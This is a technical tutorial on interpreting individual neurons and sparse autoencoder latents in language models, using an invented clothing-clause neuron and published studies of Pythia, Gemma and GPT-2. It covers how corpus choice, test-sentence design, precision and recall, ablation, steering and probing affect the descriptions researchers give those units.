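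Two of the three apparent meanings of coordinate 221, historical events and taking objects out of things, come from the kinds of text in BERT's training data, which consisted of Wikipedia and a large collection of novels. Combining the corpora might hide one of these meanings. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared pairs of corpora, the ranges of the top ten values overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other 62% of comparisons, all of the top ten sentences from one corpus had higher values than any sentence from the other, so a combined top ten would have come entirely from one corpus.

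Rare features are another difficulty, since nobody can inspect all of a large model's training data. If a feature occurs in one passage in ten million, a random sample of a million passages will miss it about 90% of the time. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive limits on how far a description's score on a sample can be from its true score. For one common score, their formula implies that reaching the same precision takes about 250 times as much data for a concept present in one example in a thousand as for one present in half of them. They also resample a dataset many times to see which descriptions recur. This can expose a description that depends on a few chance examples, but it can't reveal a feature that is absent from the dataset. Their experiments were on vision models.

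Researchers can reduce the problem by looking below the top examples. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) divides a unit's activations into 20 bands and draws 100 passages from across them, with extra weight on bands that contain few passages. Sampling general web text this way for the invented unit would probably turn up music and weather as well as cooking. The choice of corpus still mattered in their results. The best descriptions came from a corpus of 2.3 billion tokens rather than one of 24 million, although the researchers also sampled the two differently. Researchers can also use more than one corpus from the start. *NeuronScope* (2026) collects strongly activating passages from both chatbot conversations and web text.

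### Similar results with sparse autoencoders

Since the purpose of an SAE is to separate overlapping features, one might hope that a latent would have the same description in every corpus. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, checked this with latents from two open models, Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B. They collected activating passages from four corpora and had a language model describe each latent from each corpus separately. Two of their examples turned out very differently:

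| Corpus | Latent 4081 in Apertus-8B | Latent 7223 in Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile (mixed text) | Titles and headings | Bacteria, often in the context of infection |
| C4 (web text) | The ends of phrases | Diseases, viruses and bacteria |
| Wikipedia | Passive constructions with "by" | Diseases and infections |
| Computer code | Comments in assembly language | Computer viruses |

Latent 4081 looks like a similar case to coordinate 221. For latent 7223, changing the corpus was informative because it suggested that the latent represents a broader idea of infection, covering both bacteria and software. The latent could also be responding to a group of related words such as "virus" and "infection", but van der Ben and colleagues did not test this possibility.

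They picked these latents as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common either outcome is. Descriptions also varied within a single corpus. Across five random samples of the same text, the language model described another latent as responding to sections of academic papers in one sample and to technical questions from forums in another. A different description from a new corpus might therefore be due partly to chance in the sampling, so anyone who compares corpora should also repeat the search within each one.

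Top examples can also make a unit look more general than it is. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) selected latents in Gemma 3, an open model from Google, that were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it. A language model had labeled these latents from their top examples, and every label described the content of the text. The latents failed to activate up to four times as often on Serbian versions of the sentences as on English rewordings. This comparison probably overstates the drop, since Karne chose the latents using English and Russian. But that choice doesn't favor either of the two Serbian alphabets, and the latents failed to activate up to 1.35 times as often on sentences in Cyrillic as on the same sentences in Latin letters. A latent labeled "descriptions of music" might likewise fail to activate on many descriptions of music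 in languages that were rare in its top examples.

Examples from a dataset can also fail to show what a latent responds to. Neuronpedia, a public website that stores examples for SAE latents, had 45 examples for one latent studied in *From Input to Output* (2026), most of them dominated by the English word "the". *From Input to Output* tried every token in the model's vocabulary in short templates and found 22 that activated the latent, none of which appeared in the stored examples. Together with related words in Italian, Arabic, Thai and other languages, these tokens suggested that the latent responds to expressions of place. In another of the paper's tests, however, no token had any effect until the template also contained the word "Despite". A clause-level feature would be even harder to find by this method, because it depends on a whole description. Hand-written test sentences are therefore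 a better way to look beyond the corpus.

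## Testing a clothing-clause hypothesis step by step

By writing test sentences by hand, a researcher can control what changes from one sentence to the next and so distinguish between explanations that fit the same corpus examples equally well. Suppose a researcher suspects that a middle-layer neuron responds to clauses describing clothes that someone is wearing. The neuron and all its activations and firing counts below are invented. The published studies relevant to each step examined other features, so they are evidence about the methods, not about descriptive clauses.

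### From top examples to a first guess

Neuroscope, a website built by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, has a page for every neuron in a range of small language models. Each page shows the 20 texts that most activate the neuron, with its activation on every token. Suppose that in 17 of the 20 texts for one neuron, it activates on descriptions of what someone is wearing. A researcher studying this neuron first guesses that it responds to clauses that describe worn clothing.

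The researcher then usually tries to disprove the guess by hand. They cut away context, replace words, swap in synonyms, and write sentences that should leave the neuron inactive. Keeping the last word the same and always measuring there helps, because any difference must then come from the earlier words.

| Change | Text given to the model | Invented activation on "buttons" |
|---|---|---|
| None | The train was late. She wore a long grey coat with brass buttons | 4.5 |
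| Cut the sentence before | She wore a long grey coat with brass buttons | 4.4 |
| Cut the subject and verb | a long grey coat with brass buttons | 2.9 |
| Cut the garment too | brass buttons | 0.8 |
| Swap in a synonym | She wore a long grey overcoat with brass buttons | 4.1 |
| Replace the verb | She sold a long grey coat with brass buttons | 2.3 |
| Replace verb and garment | She sold a long grey radio with brass buttons | 0.4 |

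The neuron still activates without the earlier sentence, which is evidence against the idea that it detects the passage's topic. It doesn't just detect the word "buttons" either, because the sentence about the radio also contains that word but activates the neuron much less. Replacing "wore" with "sold" roughly halves the activation, so the neuron is sensitive to whether someone is wearing the coat, but a coat for sale still activates it much more than a radio does.

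*N2G* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) automates truncation and replacement. The program starts from the most active token and adds earlier tokens back until the activation is at least half its original value. It then replaces the important tokens with others that BERT rates as likely in the same place. The invented neuron's original activation is 4.5, so the program would stop once the activation reached 2.25, which would happen by the time it had restored "a long grey coat with brass buttons". It would drop "wore", and the shortened text would suggest that the neuron responds to garments whether or not anyone is wearing them.

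Foote and colleagues tried the program on 50 random neurons from each layer of a six-layer SoLU model, using Neuroscope's examples. When it predicted that a neuron would fire on a token, it was right 74% of the time on average in the first layer but only 45% in the last. They attribute the decline to neurons in later layers responding to more abstract concepts, which many words can express. Patterns made of particular tokens would presumably do badly on clothing clauses for the same reason.

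Truncation can also mislead by leaving too little text. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025), examples cut to ten tokens on either side of the active token often failed to activate the SAE latent they came from. A clause detector might likewise fail to activate on a fragment that no longer reads as a clause.

Replacing one word at a time can hide a word's effect when another word gives the same cue. In "She wore a long grey coat with brass buttons", both "wore" and "coat" point to clothing, so the neuron's activation might barely change when only one of them is replaced. The researcher could conclude that neither word matters, even though the neuron activates only when at least one of them is present. Checking the tokens after every edit is also useful, because "overcoat" may be two tokens where "coat" was one, and the swap then changes the number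 of tokens as well as the word.

### Four sets of sentences

Because a few edits to one sentence can't show how often the guess is right, the researcher writes 400 new sentences, ideally without having seen how the neuron responds to anything similar, and counts how many make it fire. This requires a threshold for firing. Foote and colleagues used half of the neuron's highest activation on any token in the training data, while Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, counted any activation above zero. If the invented neuron's maximum is 5.0, the first threshold is 2.5, and the last word of "She sold a long grey coat with brass buttons" counts as a firing only under the second rule.

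The researcher picks 2.5 in advance and counts a sentence if any token in it exceeds that.

| Set of 100 sentences | Example | Invented neuron fires on | A pure garment-word detector would fire on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn clothing, with a garment word | He had on a torn blue shirt. | 90 | 100 |
| Worn clothing, no garment word | She came dressed all in black. | 60 | 0 |
| Garments that nobody is wearing | The shirts were still on the line. | 45 | 100 |
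| Something else, no garment word | The curtains were a faded green. | 5 | 0 |

Precision is the share of firings that fit the description, and recall is the share of fitting sentences on which the neuron fires. The neuron fires on 90 + 60 = 150 sentences that describe worn clothing, out of 200, and on 45 + 5 = 50 that don't:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{150}{150 + 50} = 0.75 \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{150}{200} = 0.75$$

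The pure word detector would score 0.5 on both. (Huang and colleagues and Oikarinen and colleagues use the two names the other way round, because they treat the description as a prediction of the neuron's activity.)

The two middle rows are the most useful. A garment-word detector would fire on no sentences in the second set and all of those in the third, but the neuron fires on 60 in the second and 45 in the third. With 100 sentences per set, each count has a margin of error of about ten either way, so chance can't explain the gap.

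A detector of wearing words such as "wore", "dressed" and "had on" is harder to rule out. It would fire on most of the first set, many sentences in the second and few in the third, which is roughly what the neuron does. So the researcher should split the second set by whether each sentence contains a wearing word. If most of the 60 firings are on sentences that do, and the neuron doesn't fire on sentences like "It fell to her ankles and fastened at the throat", the case for a clause-level feature becomes much weaker. The case also weakens if the neuron fires on sentences like "He dressed the salad", which contain a wearing word but don't describe clothing.

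The counts also don't show where in the sentence the neuron fired. A neuron that fired only on "black" would be counted the same as one that was active from "dressed" to "black". A clause-level feature should stay active through the description and then stop, so the researcher needs the token activations for sentences that change subject, such as "She came dressed all in black, and the soup was cold".

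The 50 misses are easy to overlook, since top examples only show texts where the latent fired. Tian and colleagues measured misses in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, by having a language model write new texts similar to each latent's activating examples. Among 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts and 23 on at most a fifth. Poor imitation doesn't seem to explain these misses, since human judges called 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent indistinguishable from its real examples, and said the same of 83% of real examples.

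Paraphrasing is a stricter version of the synonym check. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) counts a latent as dropping out if it is active on a text but inactive on a paraphrase. In the type of SAE it studies, only a fixed number of latents can be active at once, so a latent close to the cutoff can drop out after a small change in wording. A neuron near its firing threshold could also drop out this way, so it helps to look at the activations as well as the counts.

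### What happens in ordinary text

Half of the test sentences describe worn clothing, but very few sentences in ordinary text would. Suppose 100,000 ordinary sentences include 100 that describe worn clothing and 400 that mention garments in some other way. Suppose also that the neuron fires on 75% of the first group and 45% of the second, the same rates as before, and on 100 of the remaining 99,500 sentences.

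| Ordinary sentences | Number | Invented firings |
|---|---|---|
| Describe worn clothing | 100 | 75 |
| Mention garments otherwise | 400 | 180 |
| Everything else | 99,500 | 100 |
| Total | 100,000 | 355 |

Recall is still 0.75, but precision is now 75 / 355, or about 0.21. Nothing about the neuron has changed. There are simply many more opportunities for it to fire on something else. (Recall could change too, since the 75% assumes that half of the worn-clothing sentences lack a garment word. If only a tenth did, it would be 87%.)

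Only one sentence in 1,000 describes worn clothing, so a precision of 0.21 means that a sentence on which the feature fires is about 210 times as likely to describe worn clothing as an average sentence. A detector that responded only to garment words would fire on 50 of the first 100 sentences and all 400 of the next group, for a precision of about 0.11.

The neuron fired on 5% of the unrelated test sentences but on only 0.1% of the unrelated sentences in ordinary text (100 sentences). That is plausible if the researcher filled the test set with near misses like curtains, while ordinary text is mostly about things that don't resemble clothes. If the 5% rate had held in ordinary text, the neuron would have fired on 4,975 of these sentences, and precision would have been about 0.014. A hundred hand-written sentences can't show which rate is right. Even if the neuron fired on none of them, the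 true rate could be as high as about 3%. The researcher has to run the neuron on a large sample of real text and read what it fires on, which can also reveal a second, unrelated feature that nobody thought to write sentences about.

Accuracy, the share of all sentences on which the neuron and the description agree, is useless here. The neuron scores 99.7%, and a neuron that never fired would score 99.9%. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring descriptions by randomly removing half of the correct concept labels or adding as many wrong ones. Accuracy often failed to drop, particularly for rare concepts. Only five measures passed both tests, among them correlation and F1, which combines precision and recall as

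$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Scoring a description on a mixture of top examples and random text, a common shortcut, also failed because it has trouble telling a correct description from one that is too broad. In the invented data, only 500 of the 100,000 sentences mention clothing, so a random sample of 25 has about a 12% chance of containing one. The sample would almost never include a sentence about a shirt on a washing line that left the neuron inactive.

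F1 makes it possible to compare the first guess with a broader description:

| Description | Precision, recall and F1 on the test sets | Precision, recall and F1 in ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Worn clothing | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.21, 0.75, 0.33 |
| Any clothing, worn or not | 0.98, 0.65, 0.78 | 0.72, 0.51, 0.60 |

The broader description does slightly better on the test sets and much better in ordinary text, but it leaves out that the neuron is considerably more likely to fire when someone is wearing the clothes.

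### Ablation

So far the researcher knows what the neuron's activity correlates with, but the model might not use that activity. Huang and colleagues distinguish information that a neuron encodes from information that the model uses, and only an intervention on the neuron can test whether the model uses it.

The researcher needs a prediction that depends on whether someone is wearing the clothes. "The coat she wore came down to her" probably continues with "knees", while "The coat she inherited came down to her" probably continues with "from". Both sentences contain "coat" and end with the same four words. If the neuron helps the model distinguish the two sentences, ablating it in the first should lower the logit of "knees" relative to "from". Ablating random neurons in the same layer should lower it less, and ablating this one should have little effect on text unrelated to clothes.

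The size of the effect depends on what replaces the activation. Suppose the neuron's activation on the final "her" is 4.0 in the first sentence and 1.0 in the second. Setting the first activation to zero removes both the difference of 3.0 and the 1.0 that the sentences share. Replacing it with the neuron's average over ordinary text would do nearly the same, because the neuron is almost always inactive. Replacing it with the 1.0 from the second sentence removes only the difference.

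*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts all these replacements on one scale, where +1 is the original activation and −1 is the activation from the matched sentence. Zero ablation of the invented neuron falls at about −1.7, well past the matched sentence. This position, or "dose", varies from one pair of sentences to the next, so results from zero ablation can be hard to compare.

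A small effect doesn't prove the neuron is unimportant. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer, another could compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation in the later layers of several models, although it was noisy and incomplete.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating parts are counterweights, which always oppose the ablated neuron's effect and don't need to detect that anything is missing. Suppose the clothing neuron raises the logit of "knees" by 1.0 and a later neuron responds by lowering it by 0.4. Ablating the clothing neuron removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 0.6. The researchers tested this in four models that judged whether statements were true or false. Within the range of natural activations, the opposition from most counterweights changed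 roughly in proportion to the size of the intervention. They also tested attention heads in GPT-2 Small on identifying a sentence's indirect object. Seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed the same pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

A single neuron can have a large effect in some tasks. In each of the four models, Ahmad and colleagues found one or two neurons whose swap removed 53 to 57% of the model's preference for the correct verdict. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL on tasks such as verb tense and unit conversion, and found none in which changing one neuron changed the model's behavior. A clothing neuron could fit either pattern, so it would be unwise to assume that changing it alone will have a visible effect.

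### Steering

To test the hypothesis by steering, the researcher sets the neuron to a high value on text unrelated to clothing, such as "She saw a", and checks whether the model begins to describe clothes.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, did this with SAE latents in two Gemma 2 models. At a moderate strength, a layer 22 latent associated with "hair" led the model to write about a girl in the crowd whose hair was a mess. At a higher strength, the model repeated "hair". A layer 8 latent that activated on "primary" had no useful effect at moderate strength, and at high strength the model repeated "school", as if it were continuing from "primary".

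Latents that detect something in the input and latents that push the output toward it were rarely the same, so the clothing neuron may still detect clothing even if steering with it fails. If steering succeeds, the neuron can make the model describe clothes at that strength, but it might not do so at its normal activations. The researcher should therefore try values within the normal range first.

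A steering test should also measure the effect on other concepts. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) steers the latent most associated with one concept and measures how the others change. If steering the clothing neuron raised the probability of words for furniture and food as much as words for coats, the neuron might only be making the model more descriptive.

### Logit effects

The researcher can list the tokens that the neuron's output weights make more likely, as Elhage and colleagues did for the base64 neuron. This requires no test sentences. Finding "coat", "sleeves" and "collar" at the top of the list would support a connection with clothing.

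For a neuron in a middle layer, the list of tokens whose logits it changes most may well be meaningless. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, examined five versions of GPT-2 Medium that differed only in their random starting weights. Neurons that clearly raise the logits of a related group of tokens became common only after about the middle layer. Near the last layer, many neurons lowered the logits of such a group, and these tended to fire when a token from the group did come next. A neuron that lowers the logit of "coat" could therefore be most active in descriptions of coats.

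Other neurons affect the output without favoring any group of tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found a layer-4 neuron that controls how much a head in the next layer attends to the first token, which in effect reduces the head's output. In the final layer, they found a neuron with almost no direct effect on the logits. Fixing it at higher values made the final LayerNorm shrink all the logits, so the model's predictions became less certain. Twenty random neurons used for comparison did not have this effect.

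The clothing neuron might work through later layers in a similar way, writing "someone is wearing this" to the residual stream for a later neuron to combine with "came down to her" and predict "knees". The clothing neuron's logit list would then not need to include any clothing words. Arad and colleagues found that latents in the middle layers of Gemma 2 tended to score low both as detectors of particular tokens and as drivers of the output, which fits this intermediate role. But their detector score counts how many of the tokens that most activate a latent also appear in its logit list, so a latent that responded to clothing described in many different words could also score low.

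A readable list of words in a direction's logit effects doesn't prove what the direction does, either. Ahmad and colleagues selected neurons and other directions because words for truth or falsity stood out in their logit effects. When they tested these, some had no effect on the verdict and others opposed it.

### The verdict on the invented neuron

The figures support describing this as a neuron that responds to clothing in context and fires more reliably when someone is wearing the clothing. It is clearly not a garment-word detector. The label "clauses that describe worn clothing" is too narrow, because about four in five of the neuron's firings in ordinary text would be on something else, including about half of all firings on garments that nobody is wearing.

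Even the better description needs careful wording. Huang and colleagues point out that a phrase like "clothing, specifically worn clothing" leaves it unclear whether the neuron should fire on a coat in a shop. The researcher should report the four firing rates along with the description.

To find out whether the neuron is clause-level, the researcher still has to split the second set by wearing words and check whether the activity lasts through the description and then stops. The ablation and steering tests have no results yet, so there is no evidence that the model uses the neuron to predict anything about clothes.

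## Context neurons found with labelled text in Pythia models

The tests of the invented clothing neuron started from its top examples. Researchers can also start from text labeled for a property and search a whole model for neurons that respond to it. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) did this for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Pythia is a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI.

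The features came from ten categories. Some were properties of a whole passage, such as its language, programming language or document type. Others were properties of words, such as part of speech, tense or capitalization, and a few were facts about people, such as occupation. None was about what a clause describes, so the results are evidence only about features similar to clause-level ones. The most relevant results concern context neurons, which stay active through a stretch of one kind of text, such as French or code.

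### Probes that use only a few neurons

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from a model's activations. A linear probe for one layer computes

$$\text{score} = b + w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2 + \dots + w_d a_d$$

where $a_1$ to $a_d$ are the activations of the layer's neurons, and $b$ and the weights $w$ are numbers learned from labeled examples. If the score is above zero, the probe predicts that the feature is present. An ordinary probe can use every neuron in the layer, so it may work well even if no single neuron has much to do with the feature.

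A k-sparse probe gives nonzero weight to at most $k$ neurons. When $k = 1$, the probe is a cutoff on one neuron's activation, such as "French if the activation is above 0.8".

The simplest way to choose neurons for the probe is to subtract each neuron's average activation on text without the feature from its average on text with it, then keep the neurons with the largest differences. Gurnee and colleagues found that this did about as well as several slower methods. Using the best layer for each feature, a single neuron chosen this way had an average F1 of 0.83 on new text, and eight neurons had 0.89. Randomly chosen neurons reached 0.57 and 0.76, so a moderately good score is weak evidence that a neuron is special.

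### A neuron for French

To find neurons for particular languages, Gurnee and colleagues used about 28,000 passages from the proceedings of the European Parliament, in nine languages. They averaged each neuron's activation over a passage and trained probes on these averages.

The researchers recorded the activation of the neuron that the probe had selected for French on every token, because a high average activation doesn't show that a neuron responds to French in general. A neuron that fired only on French nouns would also have a high average. The selected neuron was active on tokens in French text and almost nowhere else.

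They also compared each token's activations across contexts, which helps rule out the possibility that a neuron only detects particular words. Their clearest example is a different neuron, in layer 6 of the 16-layer model with one billion parameters. Many programming languages use the word "return", but this neuron activates on it only in Go code, so its activation must depend on the surrounding text.

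The ablation test set the neuron to zero on every token and measured the loss, which is higher when the model gives a lower probability to the token that comes next. In the 70-million-parameter model, ablating this one neuron, out of about 12,000, raised the loss on French passages by an average of 8%. If the loss started at 3.0, for example, that increase would lower the typical probability of the correct token by about a fifth.

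Setting the neuron to zero hardly changed the loss on other text because the neuron was already nearly inactive there. The 8% figure is more informative, because it is evidence that the model uses the neuron to predict French.

In the largest model, which has about 524,000 neurons, ablating one context neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. This effect was 40 times smaller than in a smaller model with 1/43 as many neurons, although the similarity between the two ratios could easily be a coincidence.

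Gurnee and colleagues think these neurons are probably monosemantic but say this is extremely difficult to prove. One problem is deciding what counts as French or code. The French neuron also fires on French names in text that isn't French, and many of the code neurons stop firing inside comments. The other problem is that a neuron might also respond to something very rare, which neither a random sample nor an average would reveal. For the French neuron, finding such a feature would require reading the examples that activate it most in kinds of text where French should hardly ever occur.

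### What each starting point can miss

A neuron in the second layer of the smallest model shows how both starting points can mislead. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to 21 compound words, such as "prime factors" and "social security", but not to text containing only one of the two words. Many single neurons separated the two groups almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text they also responded to many unrelated phrases.

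This neuron responds to "prime factors", among many other things. But when the researchers ran the model on 10 billion tokens, 16 of the neuron's top 20 examples were German words beginning with "Schönhe", such as "Schönheit" (beauty). Someone might have called it a "prime factors" neuron if they had started from labelled text, or a neuron for a few German words if they had started from top examples.

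Labelled text shows where a neuron fails to fire as well as where it fires, and it can reveal features that no single neuron represents. In the one-billion-parameter model, three neurons in the same layer responded to "social security", but each also responded to other phrases, sometimes more strongly. The examples that activated any one neuron most might therefore not have included "social security". Adding the three neurons' activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from other text.

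The main disadvantage of using labelled text is that researchers have to think of the feature first. They also have to choose the negative examples, which largely determine what the probe finds. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians. If the negative examples are the names of other people, a neuron that responds to anything political will do well. If the negative examples are random tokens, a neuron that responds to any person will do well.

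Something similar happened when they used athletes' names to find neurons for particular sports. Most of the selected neurons responded to all sorts of words connected with the sport, and the one for ice hockey seemed to respond to Canada.

Even an excellent score can hide a second use. One neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but fewer than half of its activations were on titles. Most of the others were on section headings. The test had compared titles with randomly chosen tokens, and section headings are so rare that they barely affected the score. (The invented clothing neuron's precision fell in ordinary text for a related reason.)

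A probe may need several neurons because the feature combines simpler ones, rather than because of superposition. For example, a model could represent "living female soccer player" with one neuron for living people, one for women and one for soccer. A probe with $k = 3$ would then do much better than one with $k = 1$, even though each neuron was monosemantic.

Some features had no good sparse probe. For false statements, accuracy kept improving until the probe used about 1,024 neurons, when it reached 90%. The researchers suspect that even this probe detected surprising endings rather than falsehood.

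The model may also make little use of a neuron that a probe finds. Single neurons predicted a person's gender, their occupation and whether they were alive, but ablating these neurons had very little effect on the model's answers to questions about those facts.

### Probing for descriptive clauses

The same method could be used for descriptions of sounds, clothing, music and written text. Annotators would mark every clause of each kind in a varied collection of documents. Each kind would need its own yes-or-no label, because a clause like "the drummer wore a red scarf" might count as both music and clothing.

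The negative examples for clothing should include a random sample of ordinary clauses, other clauses from the same passages, and clauses that use clothing words in other senses. The last two make neurons that detect only the passage's topic or the words themselves score badly. Adding descriptions of other things would do the same for neurons that respond to any vivid description.

The researchers would then have to turn the activations on a whole clause into one number. The table below compares the average with the highest value for three invented neurons. The first row uses the activations from the earlier example, "She wore a long grey coat with brass buttons". The last column shows the values for a clause about the weather in the same fashion article.

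| Invented neuron | Average over the clothing clause | Highest value in the clothing clause | Average over the weather clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause-level feature | 2.3 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| Detector of the word "coat" | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Passage-topic detector | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.3 |

The average value distinguishes the first two neurons, although their highest values don't. The average over the clothing clause doesn't distinguish the first and third, so the probe also needs other clauses from the same passage. Even the average could favor a neuron that fires on any garment word, since some clauses contain several. The researchers could check for this by training the probe on clauses that name a garment and testing it on clauses that don't.

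With only a small set of examples, some neurons would appear to match by chance because there are so many to choose from. Suppose the researchers had only ten clothing clauses and ten others. A neuron with random activations would have a 1 in 184,756 chance of activating more strongly on all ten clothing clauses than on any of the others. The largest Pythia model has about 524,000 neurons, so around three of them would do this by luck. Testing the selected neurons on new clauses would expose most of these false matches.

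Precision and recall would then help refine the description. If a neuron fired on nearly all the music clauses but also on many others, it might represent something broader, such as any performance, or it might be polysemantic. If it fired on few of the music clauses and almost nothing else, it might represent something narrower, such as singing. When Gurnee and colleagues probed the largest model for passive verbs, they found a neuron that fired on all of them, but also on neighboring prepositions and some other participles.

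It's hard to predict whether descriptive clauses would have their own neurons. Gurnee and colleagues argue that compound words can share neurons with little downside because a token can't complete two of them at once. They expected context features to be more likely to have dedicated neurons because they are important for prediction and can occur together. Descriptions of music and clothing can also occur together, but knowing that a clause describes clothing probably helps prediction much less than knowing it is in French.

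Whether a single neuron is enough to detect a feature may also depend on the size of the model. Some features had a good single neuron only in the larger models, while others seemed to split into more specific features, as Elhage and colleagues had also noticed. If the music feature split, a probe on one neuron ($k = 1$) would do worse in the larger model even though that model represented music in more detail.

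### Which layers contain such features

Gurnee and colleagues found context neurons mainly in the middle layers, which fits the layout that Elhage and colleagues had proposed. Neurons in roughly the first quarter of the layers seemed much more polysemantic. Part of the evidence is that they tended to have large input weights and strongly negative constant terms, which together can filter out interference between overlapping features.

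*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) proposes a more detailed account with four stages. The model first combines nearby tokens into words and names, then builds features from context. From about halfway, it turns these features into predictions, and the last layers sharpen the predictions by removing features no longer useful.

They based this partly on experiments in which they deleted a layer or swapped two neighboring ones. The models generally kept 72 to 95% of their accuracy, but deleting the first layer was catastrophic. They also applied the model's final output matrix to the residual stream after each layer to see what the model would have predicted at that point. These early predictions hardly improved during the second stage, which suggests its layers build features without yet using them to choose a token.

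Descriptive clauses would fit into the second stage, but Lad and colleagues did not test them. Their evidence that features form in that stage comes mostly from other researchers' work on facts, places, sentiment and truth. They also warn that the stages overlap and that individual tokens may not follow the general pattern.

The first-layer neurons that Gibson found in GPT-2 Small are an exception to this layout, partly because of the model's architecture. GPT-2 runs attention before the MLP in each block, while Pythia runs the two in parallel. Neurons in Pythia's first layer therefore receive input only from the current token and can't be context neurons.

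Gibson found these neurons using the model's weights rather than labeled text or top examples. The method calculated how much each vocabulary token would raise or lower a neuron's input if the token appeared earlier in the text. It took a scaling factor for the attention heads from a single sample text. Gibson then kept the neurons for which at least 20 tokens had a large effect, and had a language model label more than 100 of them from each neuron's 50 most influential tokens.

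A few of these neurons look relevant to descriptive clauses. One has "song", "guitar", "concert" and "listening" among its top tokens, and the language model labeled it as music production and performance. Another, labeled "Narrative Descriptions", has "wearing", "loud", "smell", "shirt" and "silence". The labels are not always reliable. A neuron labeled as hardware and electronics also has "wearing", "jacket", "leather" and "costume" near the top of its token list.

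Context neurons are probably not clause-level features, because the attention heads they depend on average over a long stretch of earlier text. A word like "loud" would still affect the neurons' activations several sentences later.

The most direct evidence about clauses and layers comes from a study of Greek grammar, *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues, 2026). It used sentences like "The teacher that the student likes is leaving". In Greek, the words inside the relative clause can also come in the order "likes the student" without changing who likes whom, so the study concerns syntax rather than what a clause describes.

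The main experiment used 128 sentences and a Greek-tuned model with eight billion parameters. For each layer, Zacharopoulos and colleagues summarized the residual stream with four statistics (mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis), once for the tokens up to and including "that" and once for the tokens after it. They trained probes to predict the word order from these four statistics.

Before the clause boundary, the probes did no better than chance in any layer, because the two versions of a sentence are identical up to that point and the model can't see later words. After the boundary, the probes beat chance from the early layers onward, did best in the middle layers, and fell back toward chance in the last ones. The pattern was the same with 1,024 sentences and in two related models.

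The middle-layer peak is weaker evidence than it seems. Both versions contain the same words, and the four statistics ignore word order, so the statistics would be the same for both versions before the first layer. They can differ only after attention has mixed information between positions, so the probes would improve over the early layers anyway. The four statistics could also miss information that individual neurons represent clearly.

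Zacharopoulos and colleagues also trained a probe on layers 20 to 31 and tested it on earlier layers. In the early layers where it did significantly worse than chance, it classified nearly all sentences as subject-first, including 99.3% of the verb-first sentences and 98.0% of those that really were subject-first. The researchers interpret the 99.3% as a sign that late layers recode the sentences toward the standard order, but the figure mostly reflects the probe's tendency to give the same answer. Better evidence for a change is that the probe tended to rank the sentences the wrong way round, and that the signs of the probes' weights flipped at around layer 22.

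Sentence pairs like these could also help test a clothing neuron. In Greek, "the coat that the teacher wears" describes the same thing in either word order, so a neuron that tracks the description should be about equally active by the end of both versions. If it were much more active for one order, it would probably be responding at least partly to syntax.

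## GPT-2 XL neurons described by GPT-4, and what followed

Labeling text or writing test sentences for one neuron can take hours, and a large model has hundreds of thousands of neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had GPT-4 describe every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and then score its own descriptions. Most researchers who evaluate SAE latents still use some version of this procedure.

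The studies below are mainly evidence about how much to trust a description written by a language model, such as "clauses that describe music". None of them was designed to find clause-level features.

### Describing a neuron and predicting its activity

According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), Bills and colleagues ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts through GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, they then gave GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, listing the activation next to each token, and GPT-4 wrote a short description of the neuron.

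In the second step, called simulation, GPT-4 received only the description and some new text, and predicted the neuron's activation on each token, using a scale from 0 to 10. The prediction was the average of the possible values, weighted by the probability GPT-4 gave each one. If GPT-4 gave "5" a probability of 60% and "6" a probability of 40%, the prediction would be 5.4.

The third step compares the predictions with the real activations. Suppose a neuron responds only to clauses that describe how music sounds, and the text is "The violin sounded very thin", where each word is one token.

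| Token | Real activation | Predicted from "music" | Predicted from "how music sounds" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| violin | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| sounded | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| very | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| thin | 7 | 5 | 7 |

The neuron is only weakly active on "violin" because the sentence could still have been about the violin's price. The score is the correlation between the real activations $a$ and the predictions $p$:

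$$r = \frac{\sum (a - \bar{a})(p - \bar{p})}{\sqrt{\sum (a - \bar{a})^2 \, \sum (p - \bar{p})^2}}$$

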